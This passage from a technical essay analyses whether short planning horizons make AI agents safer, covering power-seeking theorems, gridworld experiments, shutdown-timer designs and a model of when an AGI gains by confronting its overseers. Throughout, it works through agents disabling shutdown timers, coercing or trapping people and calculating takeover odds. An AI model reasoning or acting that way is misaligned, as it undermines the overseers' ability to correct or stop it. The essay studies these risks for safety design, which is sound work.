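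An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent earns 10 in a day if it only trades. It can also spend part of the day preparing for the next day, which lowers its own return by 2 and raises the next agent's by 5. A never prepares and A′ always does.

| Agent running yesterday | Agent running today | Today's return |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 |
| A′ | A′ | 13 |
| A′ | A | 15 |
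| A | A′ | 8 |

Over 100 days, a sequence of A agents earns 1,000. A sequence of A′ agents earns 8 on the first day and 13 on each of the other 99, which comes to 1,295.

Shavit objected that any single A′ would do better by defecting. It could see what its predecessor had prepared, use it, and skip its own preparations, which would give it 15 instead of 13. Its predecessor has already shut down and can't take the benefit back. An agent that truly maximises its one-day return would therefore behave like A in any environment. The commenter answered that A′ doesn't need to reason about cooperating with its future self, because preparing is simply how it acts.

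Shavit and the commenter are both right, but about different questions. Shavit's argument is about what an agent chooses, and an agent that reasons only about today's return won't prepare. The commenter's argument is about which agent an owner ends up with by keeping the one that earns more, and that depends on how the owner compares them. If A and A′ each manage a separate account for 100 days, A′ averages 12.95 a day and A averages 10, so the owner keeps A′. If they take turns at random on the same account, each is equally likely to follow an agent that prepared, so both receive the same benefit on average. A then earns 2 more per day because it never spends time preparing, and the owner keeps A.

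A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* draws a similar distinction for machine learning. The commenter expects training that adjusts an agent's individual actions to encourage defection, but thinks selection among whole policies, or rules for choosing actions, might produce some collusion. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) likewise judges motivations by how much influence they gain over an AI system's behaviour in deployment. An owner who keeps whichever account has grown most gives A′ this kind of influence, whether or not A′ was aiming for it. Later experiments on incentives across episodes test whether training has such effects.

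Participants in Shavit's thread also tried to define a measure that would favour truly short-sighted agents. They took an agent's daily return after a long run of agents of the same kind and subtracted the best return that any agent could have earned in the same position. On the figures above, A scores 10 − 10 = 0 and A′ scores 13 − 15 = −2, so A does better. But one commenter noticed that an agent could also score well by setting traps that make any successor lose money if it departs from the agent's strategy. Suppose each agent arranges its trades so that its successor earns 13 by making the same arrangements and only 5 by doing anything else. The score is then 13 − 13 = 0, the highest possible. Each later agent has a purely selfish reason to continue, though the first would still have no reason to start. The commenter thought such traps would be very hard or impossible to set with stock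 trades alone, but was thinking of an AI system with more options.

Some agents might even cooperate with their successors without traps. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 points in the next episode. An agent that always presses it gets 1 − 10 = −9 points in every episode after the first, while one that never presses gets 0. A perfectly myopic agent should press, since its present choice can't change what its predecessor did. But the agents in successive episodes reason alike and know this, so an agent may conclude that if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too. By this reasoning, which the essay calls superrationality, it would expect to be 9 points better off by not pressing.

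Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by the effects it causes, rejects this reasoning. Shavit's objection is also strong when the agent can see what its predecessor did, because the predecessor's choice is then no longer in doubt. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on the agent's decision theory. The essay suggests designing agents with a "dumb" decision theory, so that they would always defect against copies of themselves and never create agents that reason differently.

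Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect without any unusual decision theory. In a variation of the example, pressing the button still gives 1 point now but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. If an agent doesn't know which step it is at and thinks there is a probability p that it is past step 1,000, its expected loss from pressing is 10p points. It should refrain if p is above 10 per cent, even though it cares only about its own current step. The essay applies this to an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use, which might behave deceptively because it could already be in use.

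Redwood Research extends this argument in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026). An agent that seeks only reward for its current actions might believe that someone will change that reward later, or that it is in a simulation run by someone else. A high-stakes situation may occur only a handful of times in reality, while people or AI systems could easily simulate it many times. If an agent thinks there are 99 simulated versions of its situation for every real one, it may care more about what the people running the simulations want than what its developers want. This would undermine the assumption that nothing after the deadline can affect a one-day agent, but only if the agent took such possibilities seriously and guessed what these distant people wanted.

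### When the window never closes

Owners may also give one agent a rolling window to avoid restarting agents. Carlsmith expects demand for agents with long-term goals because people want to automate long tasks, such as running factories and companies. He accepts that short-sighted systems could do parts of this work while people stay involved, but he expects competition to push towards fuller automation.

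Holtman sees three safety benefits in a rolling planning window of N steps. The agent never starts a plan that takes more than N steps to pay off, so its overseers have less to foresee. Mistakes in its goals about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And people could exploit its short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

Unlike a fixed-window agent, though, it always has another stretch of time to protect. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate a shutdown button.

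Suppose people will shut an agent down at hour 100 and that it can prevent this with three hours of effort. If its fixed window also ends at hour 100, it has no reason to try. With a rolling window of 24 hours, it has no reason to try at hour 50, because the shutdown lies beyond its horizon. After hour 79 it does have a reason, because preventing the shutdown would leave it 21 of the next 24 hours for work, which is more than the time remaining before the shutdown. People could use this short-sightedness, as Holtman suggests, for instance by moving the off switch out of the agent's reach two days before they need it.

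A rolling window can also lead an agent to improve itself far more than a fixed one of the same length. Suppose each hour of self-improvement makes the agent 10 per cent faster. With 24 hours ahead of it, an optimal plan is to improve itself for 13 hours and work for the other 11, which produces about 38 units instead of the 24 it would produce by working the whole time. An agent with a fixed window carries out this plan and starts work after 13 hours. If the window rolls forward and the agent replans every hour, it always has 24 hours ahead and so always puts self-improvement first. After 100 hours, it would be nearly 14,000 times as fast as at the start but would have produced nothing.

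In practice, improvements usually become harder to find, so an agent would probably start work eventually. The example still shows that Holtman's first benefit has a limit. A rolling window rules out any single investment that takes too long to produce a net gain, but the agent can keep making quick investments for as long as it runs.

### Harm after the deadline

Suppose a one-day agent could add a dollar to its account by selling the spare parts that a power station will need next week. It would sell them, no matter how many people lost electricity as a result. An agent that planned to run factories for decades would have reason to keep the power station working, at least until it had another source of power, even if it didn't care about people at all.

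Carlsmith contrasts the passive damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown, which may be terrible, with the danger from an AI system that seeks power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up, whereas a power-seeking AI system would actively oppose them. Once a one-day agent stops defending what it has seized, only passive damage remains, provided that the agent leaves no copies or sub-agents behind.

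That supports Shavit's expectation of limited damage where the harm depends on the agent's continuing effort, such as keeping the owners of stolen servers locked out. It gives much less support where the harm lasts or grows without the agent. Publishing a bank's passwords takes minutes, and nobody can make them secret again. A program the agent releases to gather computing power could keep spreading after midnight.

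The designers could try to make the agent take later damage into account. If they subtract points for damage over the following year, the agent has a reason to influence events after the first day. They could instead ask human judges to estimate the future damage before midnight and subtract points then. That keeps the horizon at one day, but it gives the agent a reason to hide the damage from the judges until midnight.

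## Theorems and gridworld calculations on discounting

Each example so far gave the agent one goal, but testing how a short horizon affects convergent goals requires comparing many final goals in one environment, then repeating the comparison with a smaller discount factor. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about such comparisons. Some of its results hold at every discount factor, but its conclusion about avoiding shutdown holds only at γ = 1, where the agent doesn't discount.

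### How the theorems compare goals

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. Each has finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy picks an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields a larger discounted sum of rewards.

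Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The weights of the later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER, whatever the discount factor.

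The phrase "most reward functions" has a special meaning in these theorems. The rewards in any reward function can be assigned to the states in different ways. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another action, if at least as many of these arrangements favour it as favour the other, whichever reward function one starts from. The definition allows ties and does not require a large majority.

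In the paper's main example, an agent can switch itself off for good, go left or go right. Left and right each lead through an entrance to two further states. On the right, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. The left side is the same except that the agent can stay in only one of its two states, so the right side offers everything the left side does and a little more.

### What holds at every discount factor

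Proposition 6.6 in the paper shows that a state has at least as much POWER as another, for most distributions of reward functions, if the paths available from it include a copy of the useful paths available from the other. Proposition 6.9 shows that one action is optimal rather than another for most reward functions if the paths that follow it include a copy of those that follow the other, and the agent can reach the states concerned only through these actions. In the example, going right is optimal rather than going left for most reward functions at every γ from 0 to 1.

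The proof pairs up reward functions. Suppose some arrangement of the rewards makes left better. Swapping the rewards of each state on the left and its counterpart on the right then makes right better, because the right side has a copy of every path on the left and now offers at least what the left side offered before. Every arrangement that favours left thus has a partner that favours right. The discount factor makes no difference because each path and its copy visit matching states at the same times, so discounting shrinks their rewards equally.

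A result can hold at every γ and still describe no bias at γ = 0, where the agent goes wherever the next reward is highest. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, the left and right entrances are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the two actions are equally likely to be optimal, as Turner and colleagues point out.

The copied paths have to match step for step, and few realistic environments are that regular. Theorem 6.13 drops this requirement by setting γ = 1 and judging policies by their average reward over unlimited time. Only rewards in the states or cycles where the agent finally settles then matter. If the long-run destinations available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, and neither set overlaps with the remaining destinations, the agent tends to end up in the larger set.

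A corollary shows that most reward functions make it optimal, on average reward, to avoid being shut down. An off state is a single destination with no way out, while an agent that stays on can usually choose among several. The paper applies this to Pac-Man, treating "game over" as a permanent state. A player about to run into a ghost can reach thousands of long-run patterns by turning away and only one by continuing. Turning away is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are very different from the game's score.

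An agent that maximises average reward over unlimited time could spend a million steps securing its off switch and lose nothing, because a finite number of steps does not affect the average. The strongest theorem about shutdown applies to this kind of agent, which is the least like Shavit's one-day trader. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly increases POWER at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. They leave it to future work to connect the optimal choices at γ = 1 with those just below it. The claim that agents with γ near 1 will accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

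### A fork between off and on

A simplified version of their environment illustrates what happens between γ = 0 and γ = 1. An agent has two actions. One switches it off permanently, and the other takes it to a hub. From the hub, it must move at the next step to one of n permanent states of its choice. Every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

Call the rewards of the off state and the hub X and H, and let M be the highest reward among the n permanent states. As an average per step, switching off is worth X and staying on is worth (1 − γ)H + γM. Since X is uniform, the probability that it lies below any number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. The probability that staying on is optimal is therefore the average of (1 − γ)H + γM. The average of H is 1/2 and the average of the highest of n uniform numbers is n/(n + 1), which gives

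P(on) = (1 − γ)/2 + γn/(n + 1).

With three permanent states, the probability that the agent prefers to stay on is 0.50 at γ = 0, 0.625 at γ = 0.5, 0.725 at γ = 0.9 and 0.75 at γ = 1. The bias towards staying on is therefore proportional to γ and disappears only at γ = 0. Adding permanent states strengthens the bias, but only up to a limit that depends on γ. At γ = 0.1, even a million permanent states would raise the probability to only 0.55. With one permanent state there is no bias at any γ, because an agent that stays on has only one option.

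If the options are further away, so that the agent has to pass through d states before it can choose, the bias is multiplied by γ^d instead of γ. With a fixed window of T steps, the factor is (T − d)/T, or zero if the window ends before the agent gets to choose. The table gives the probability that staying on is optimal when there are three permanent states.

| Horizon | One state on the way | Ten states on the way |
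|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5002 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.587 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.748 | 0.726 |
| γ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Window of 2 steps | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Window of 10 steps | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| Window of 100 steps | 0.748 | 0.725 |

A fixed window has a threshold. An agent with a ten-step window has no bias towards staying on to reach options that open up after the tenth step, while a discounting agent always has some bias, even if it is very small.

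A short horizon reduces the reward an agent would give up to stay on much more than it reduces the probability that the agent prefers to stay on. At γ = 0.5, staying on earns an average of 0.125 more units of total discounted reward than switching off. The average advantage is about 2 units at γ = 0.9 and 24.5 at γ = 0.99. Moving from 0.5 to 0.99 thus multiplies the average advantage by nearly 200, but raises the chance of preferring to stay on by only about an eighth.

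Proposition 6.9 does not cover this fork. An agent that switches off collects the same reward at every later step, and no path through the hub does the same, because the agent can't stay there. Averaging over uniform rewards still favours staying on, but particular sets of rewards can favour switching off. For example, the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 can be assigned to the off state, the hub and the three permanent states in 120 ways. Switching off is better in 48 of these at γ = 0.9 and in 66 at γ = 0.1.

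The reversal comes from orders in which the hub has reward 1 and the off state 0.99. An agent that goes to the hub must move on to 0.5 a step later, so even at γ = 0.1 it does better by taking 0.99 forever. If the agent could stay at the hub, the proposition would apply, and switching off would be better in exactly half of the orders. So for agents with short horizons, whether "most" goals favour survival can depend on a detail such as whether the agent can pause on the way.

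### Short-term POWER

The bias towards survival fades as γ falls, but the POWER of being on does not have to fall. Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for several states in their example, with uniform rewards. The off state has POWER 1/2 at every γ, since its one reward averages 1/2. A state on the right where the agent can stay has POWER 2/3 at every γ, because the agent can pick the better of two rewards. On the left, the state where the agent can stay has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 for the most short-sighted agents to about 0.58 at γ = 1, because an agent that prefers the other left-hand state can spend only every second step there.

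POWER can stay constant while the bias fades because the agent maximises discounted reward, not POWER. In the fork with three permanent states, the hub has POWER 3/4 at every γ, and the off state has 1/2. But a perfectly myopic agent at the fork counts only the reward for arriving at the hub, while the hub's POWER depends on the rewards that come afterwards. Going to the hub therefore gives this agent more POWER than going to the off state, but is no more likely to be optimal.

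Most patient agents can also do better by choosing a state with less POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two states with POWER 3/4 and 2/3, both at γ = 1. The state with less POWER is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions, because the other is a detour. The detour's additional options greatly benefit the minority of agents that need them, which raises the average that POWER measures.

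In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) remarks that greedier policies "might tend" to accumulate short-term POWER, meaning POWER calculated with γ near 0, while very patient ones might accumulate long-term POWER. He proves a narrower claim, that when rewards are independent and moves are predictable, the actions that lead to the most POWER at γ = 0 are those that lead to the state with the most possible next states.

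Suppose one corridor leads to a room with five doors, each opening onto a broom cupboard, and another leads to a room with two doors, one of which opens onto the street. At γ = 0, the first room has more POWER because it offers more choices for the next step. When γ is near 1, the second room has more because the street leads to the rest of the city. Turner gives an abstract example in which the ranking of two actions reverses in the same way.

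He also proves that at γ = 1, staying put, when possible, is always among the actions that seek the most POWER. If an agent that doesn't discount stays put, it can still reach everything later that it can reach now, so no move can raise its expected POWER. An agent with a short horizon can increase its POWER by moving closer to its options. This gives the hedged remark some support, but the proof concerns which actions raise POWER, not which ones short-sighted agents choose.

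### POWER in mazes

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER for agents on small grids. At each step, an agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. He drew many reward functions, each of which gave every cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1. He then found the optimal policy for each reward function and averaged the results according to the POWER formula. He repeated this for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

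One grid was a maze with 31 open cells. For an agent with γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at all junctions, regardless of their location. This follows from the formula, because as γ approaches 0, the POWER of an agent with k possible next cells approaches k/(k + 1), the average of the highest of k random rewards. Counting staying put as an option, this limit is 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a three-way junction.

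As γ rose, POWER became concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with equally many exits. From one, an agent needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner, while from the other it can reach any cell in seven. This difference matters only to a far-sighted agent. He found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells, and suggests that far-sighted agents may be more likely to compete because they value the same few places.

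The word "concentrated" describes how states rank by POWER here, and could mislead a reader about how much their POWER differs. In the animation of the maze, the colours run from the lowest to the highest POWER at each value of γ, so even small differences fill the whole scale. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues limits the difference in POWER between two states to at most 1 − γ if they can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by no more than 0.01.

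A far-sighted agent in the wrong part of the maze can walk back, losing only a few steps' reward out of a long future. It can lose much more from changes it can't undo, as in the fork. These single-agent mazes contain no such changes, so they are better evidence of which positions an agent prefers than of how hard it would fight to survive.

A second agent can make a position harder to escape. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) put two agents in the same maze. Agent H, which represents a human, learns first. The researchers then freeze its policies and train agent A, which represents a powerful AI system, to respond to them. The two agents' rewards are statistically independent, so neither has a built-in incentive to help or hinder the other. The researchers examine whether positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

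They did so at both horizons. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all combinations of positions, first when the agents could share a cell and then when they could not. A correlation of −1 would mean that whatever helps one agent always hurts the other.

| Discount factor | Agents may overlap | Agents may not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

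A short horizon did not make the agents' interests more compatible. When the agents could overlap, the correlation was more negative for the short-sighted pair. Agent H had less POWER when agent A stood at a junction with many immediate options. In one comparison, H's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.653 when A moved from a corridor next to H to a more distant junction.

The rule against overlapping reversed that comparison, to 0.640 and 0.651, because A now blocked H's way when the two were adjacent. Both short-sighted agents lost POWER when they were next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart, and the correlation became less negative. For the far-sighted pair, the rule increased the conflict between their interests. Agent A had its highest POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H had low POWER in that corridor.

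Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this advantage from trapping appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they describe the observation as anecdotal and don't publish the data behind it. It fits the pattern in the fork, since trapping someone takes several steps and benefits the agent for as long as the trap holds. But the fork's bias fades gradually, while this observation suggests that a particular strategy can become valuable with only a small increase in the discount factor. A designer who tested an agent at γ = 0.9 and found no sign of trapping could not assume it would be absent at γ = 0.95.

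The correlations measure how consistently the agents' interests conflict, not how much each would lose. A high POWER value also does not mean that an agent would trap the other. In reply to a comment, Harris explained that agent A valued being able to block H by standing in the mouth of the corridor, but preferred to keep its own options open. The researchers describe their results as existence proofs grounded in anecdotal examples, far from a systematic study.

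All of these grids use discounting. A commenter asked whether, if power means having options, people must lose power as they age because their lives are finite. Harris thought so, and suggested an experiment in which an agent enters a permanent "death" state after N turns, which would come close to a fixed window. Distant cells would presumably lose their value as the deadline approached, until only the agent's immediate surroundings mattered.

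### What a count of goals can show

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal. In an appendix, they define a version of POWER for agents that can't find the best policy. Their example environment has five possible final states, two of which can be reached only by finding one action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, a beginner acting at random has POWER 1/2, an agent that knows of three final states has 3/4, and one that knows of all five has 5/6. An agent's POWER can therefore grow with its ability even if its horizon stays the same.

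In his thesis, Turner extends the results beyond optimal agents by showing that power-seeking tendencies arise for a wide range of decision-making procedures whose parameters can be changed to give them different targets. He also proves a lower bound on the strength of these tendencies, according to which the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake. This weakens the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but it doesn't establish how likely each setting is.

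Counting every arrangement of rewards equally doesn't show which ones developers will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2026) builds a stronger objection on this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines an agent that values being switched off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The count would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements.

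Thorstad compares this with a person who can help an old woman across the street or rob her. The person would rob her if the values he assigns to these two outcomes were swapped, and if he could also blackmail or murder her, far more of the possible assignments of values would lead him to harm her. These possibilities don't make him more likely to harm her, because he got his values from his upbringing and moral learning, not at random. Similarly, an AI system that learns values from good, if imperfect, training might be much less prone to power-seeking than we would expect from counting the possible assignments.

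He illustrates a related problem with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and the theorems now imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, the number of states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either.

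The horizon has the same effect in Dreamland as at the fork. A far-sighted agent with random rewards would tend to enter Dreamland because it offers thousands of states to choose from. At γ = 0, the agent would compare only the first sheep-counting state with the hub and be indifferent on average. Shortening the horizon thus weakens any bias that the number of states produces, including one that designers might want.

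Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't establish the claim that matters for catastrophe. An agent might avoid shutdown without seeking anything like control over humanity, and POWER in the formal sense is equally useful for saving whales or drinking green tea. His summary goes further than the original paper by ranking shutdown below both left and right at every discount factor. That ranking requires a step-for-step copy, which the paper's example lacks because the agent can't stay in either entrance. The paper's conclusion about shutdown depends instead on the result at γ = 1.

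In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires about complete possible worlds rather than rewards for single states. He finds that such an agent, if rational, is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires, and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such, though these may overlap with having more choices in a particular decision.

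Turner and colleagues can change γ while holding a reward function fixed, but in Gallow's model, Sia's desires already include how much she cares about each part of the future. His model is therefore less suited to isolating the effect of the horizon, and his results, like Tarsney's, don't simply carry over to a one-day agent.

Gallow's distinction between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue does carry over. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much of his time and might fail. Similarly, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her mind or inventing new technology first would delay the delivery. POWER measures the benefit of being in a state, without deducting what it takes to get there. For an agent with a short horizon, that deduction often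 determines whether the state is worth pursuing.

### Putting a price on staying on

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, includes such a cost. In his model, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) earns a reward r at every step while people remain in control, and they shut it down with probability p after each step. Alternatively, it can confront them. That costs it C and the current step's reward, always succeeds, and removes the risk of shutdown for good. The values of the two strategies are

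cooperate: r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and confront: γr/(1 − γ) − C.

If the missed reward is the only downside of confrontation, confrontation is the better strategy whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + √p), where p is the chance of shutdown per step. This threshold is about 0.76 when p is 10 per cent, 0.91 when p is 1 per cent, and 0.99 when p is 0.01 per cent.

The model also sets a limit on how much reward an agent would give up to confront people. With r = 1, the limit is 48.75 units, or nearly 49 steps' reward, for an agent with γ = 0.99 facing a 1 per cent risk. It falls to 3.74 for an agent with γ = 0.9, even though that agent's risk is 10 per cent. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, the limit is −0.33, so the agent would not confront people even if it had to give up nothing extra.

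Unlike the fork, this model has a safe discount factor, because the agent misses a step's reward when it confronts people. If it missed no reward, confrontation at C = 0 would be better at every γ above zero. If confrontation took ten steps without reward instead of one, and people couldn't interrupt it, the threshold at a 1 per cent risk would rise from 0.91 to about 0.97. The payback inequality still applies, but the agent has more lost steps to recover. With the same 1 per cent risk and one missed step, an agent with a fixed window benefits from confrontation only if its window is at least 15 steps.

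Saklakov concludes that an AGI with enough capability and a long enough time horizon will choose confrontation unless alignment or institutions prevent it. The model varies the horizon but not the capability, since every takeover in it succeeds. Suppose a takeover succeeds with probability q, and people shut the agent down if it fails. With C = 0 and a 1 per cent risk per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 should attempt a takeover if q is above about 51 per cent. The threshold rises to 88 per cent at γ = 0.95 and almost 100 per cent at γ = 0.91. A more patient agent would therefore accept lower odds of success, and a more capable agent might need less patience.

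He also overstates how general the motive is. Citing Turner and colleagues, he writes that almost any reward function leads an agent to avoid shutdown, and he treats the exceptions as negligible. By "most", Turner and colleagues mean only that at least as many arrangements favour one option as the other. In the fork with three permanent states, one agent in four prefers to be switched off even at γ = 1. He avoids the issue in his formulas by giving the agent the same positive reward for every step it stays on and nothing afterwards, so they describe an agent that already prefers to keep running.

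Saklakov argues that if the agent loses nothing by confronting people, there is no stable peace, because they will expect an attack and try to shut it down first. If it would lose by confronting them, both sides can rationally leave each other alone. He is writing about agents whose values weigh heavily against confrontation, but a short horizon can have the same effect. At γ = 0.8 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, for example, the agent does better by cooperating.

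That peace would depend on how people behave. If they became nervous and raised the risk to 10 per cent per step, the threshold would fall to 0.76 and the same agent would do better by confronting them. To have no reason to confront them at any level of risk, the agent would need a discount factor of 1/2 or less, and even that figure assumes that it gives up at least one step's reward to take over.

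## Agent designs that limit the horizon

A result such as Saklakov's is useful only to designers who can fix an agent's horizon and know that it will stay fixed. The most direct way to fix the horizon is to write it into the procedure the agent uses to choose actions. The agent is then short-sighted by definition, and designers can try to prove what follows from that. Such a proof applies to a real machine only if the machine follows that procedure under the conditions the proof assumes.

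### A planner that stops after N steps

Holtman proposes a rolling-window agent with a learning system and a planner. The learning system keeps a record of past states and actions and uses it to predict which state will follow an action. The planner simulates the next N steps with these predictions and looks for the policy with the highest total reward over those steps. The agent takes the first action of that policy, observes the result and plans again.

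Holtman calls this counterfactual planning because the designers deliberately give the planner a false model, in which the world ends after N steps. The learning system may have plenty of evidence that the world goes on, but that evidence doesn't affect the plan, so the agent doesn't become more far-sighted as it learns.

Holtman's first benefit, that the agent makes no slow investments, holds only if the agent's reward doesn't depend on forecasts. Suppose an agent runs a company, plans one day ahead, and is rewarded according to the share price. Announcing a factory that takes five years to build can raise the share price that day, because investors expect later profits. The agent then has reason to start the factory, or at least to announce it.

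The second benefit, a reward function that is easier to make safe, has a downside. Suppose the reward function of a farm-management agent mistakenly gives a million points for barren soil ten years from now. If the agent plans only a week ahead, it won't work towards barren soil. But a correct penalty for barren soil would have no effect either, so if a method raises this week's harvest and slowly ruins the soil, the agent will use it.

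As an example of the third benefit, people fighting an agent that plans an hour ahead could offer it batteries they rigged to fail the next day, and it would accept them even if it knew about the defect. This helps people only if the fight lasts longer than the agent's planning horizon.

Holtman acknowledges that a real agent usually can't compute the best policy and has to approximate it. If the agent does this by searching through simulated N-step futures, the horizon is still built into the program. If designers instead train a neural network to score well over N steps, the network is not guaranteed to have that horizon.

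### A time limit that the agent leaves out of its plans

Holtman's other agent leaves three interlocks out of its plans. One is a timer, meant for the case where its human overseers become unable to act. The real agent follows its plan in "go" mode, and once the mode changes to "stop" it does nothing from then on. The planning model has no modes, so the agent keeps working after the timer runs out in every future it simulates.

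Giving an agent a short horizon weakens different goals than removing its shutdown timer does. Suppose an agent produces one unit an hour and a timer will stop it at hour 24. It could spend three hours disabling the timer. It could also spend 100 hours on research that would make it 20 times as fast.

| Agent | Disables the timer | Starts the research |
|---|---|---|
| Plans 1,000 hours ahead, timer in its model | yes | yes |
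| Plans 1,000 hours ahead, timer left out | no | yes |
| Plans 12 hours ahead, timer in its model | yes, after hour 15 | no |
| Plans 12 hours ahead, timer left out | no | no |

The long-term planner whose model omits the timer expects to run for 1,000 hours, so disabling the timer would only waste three of them. But it starts the research, and the timer stops it about a quarter of the way through. The 12-hour planner that knows about the timer would not benefit from the research. But once the timer has less than nine hours left, this agent gains by disabling it, since it could then work for nine of the next 12 hours. Designers who worry about both goals could combine the two methods, as in the last row.

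Only the simulated agent maximises the reward function, and the real agent copies its actions. Holtman therefore argues that people confuse the two when they expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice that the timer reduces its reward and start resisting it. An observer can still describe the real agent as maximising something, such as a score of 1 for every action that follows its program and 0 for any other, but this kind of description can make any behaviour look rational.

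The agent may interfere with its stop mechanisms for other reasons. Holtman describes a paperclip-making agent that considers threatening to kill people unless they help it. The agent plans as if the stop button has no effect, but the threat is more likely to work if it first blocks people's access to the button. If the overseers would always reach the button first, the agent has no reason to try this. Otherwise, people may have to hope that the plan's high expected score triggers the interlock on the agent's power before it acts. A short horizon would prevent such coercion only if the agent needed more than N steps to benefit from it.

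The false model also creates a practical problem. Because the agent never expects to stop, it may be halfway through rewiring a building when the timer runs out. Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could then follow a prepared shutdown procedure instead of doing nothing.

Thornley's proposal also leaves the agent's horizon long, but it changes the agent's preferences instead of its model of the world, so the agent can plan with an accurate model, unlike Holtman's agent with the timer. Thornley's agents should have no preference between lives of different lengths. Such an agent can still value distant results, unlike a short-sighted agent. If two plans both end in shutdown at hour 1,000, it will prefer the one that includes the research. But it has no preference between a life that ends at hour 24 and one that ends at hour 1,000, so it has no reason to give up three hours' work to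 get the longer life. The design deals with shutdown but leaves the agent's reasons for gaining resources and capabilities largely in place.

### The sealed room

All these agents can act on the whole world during their time window. Shavit's one-day trader could rob a bank because the money would reach its account the same day. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design in which the outside effects of the agent's actions come too late to earn it any reward. The design aims to prevent a reinforcement learner from taking over the world to control its own reward.

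BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a set number of steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

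Suppose an episode has ten steps, and at step six BoMAI considers persuading the operator to leave and rent a thousand servers for it. The operator would have to open the door to do this, which would end the episode. BoMAI would lose the rewards for the last four steps, and its total reward would be final before the servers were running. The servers might help it in the next episode, but it gives no weight to that episode's rewards. If it made the request at step ten instead, it would avoid losing any rewards but still gain none from the servers.

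This reasoning depends on the rewards coming before the outside effects, not on the length of the episode. An episode could last a week, as long as the door stayed shut throughout. In Shavit's proposal, by contrast, a one-day limit is safe only if the agent can't do much harm in a day.

Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might seek power inside the room. For instance, it has some reason to prevent the episode from ending early. If the operator walked out with four steps left and an expected reward of 0.8 for each, BoMAI would lose 3.2 in expected reward. It therefore still has a limited form of self-preservation, which is an interest in keeping the operator in the room until the time limit.

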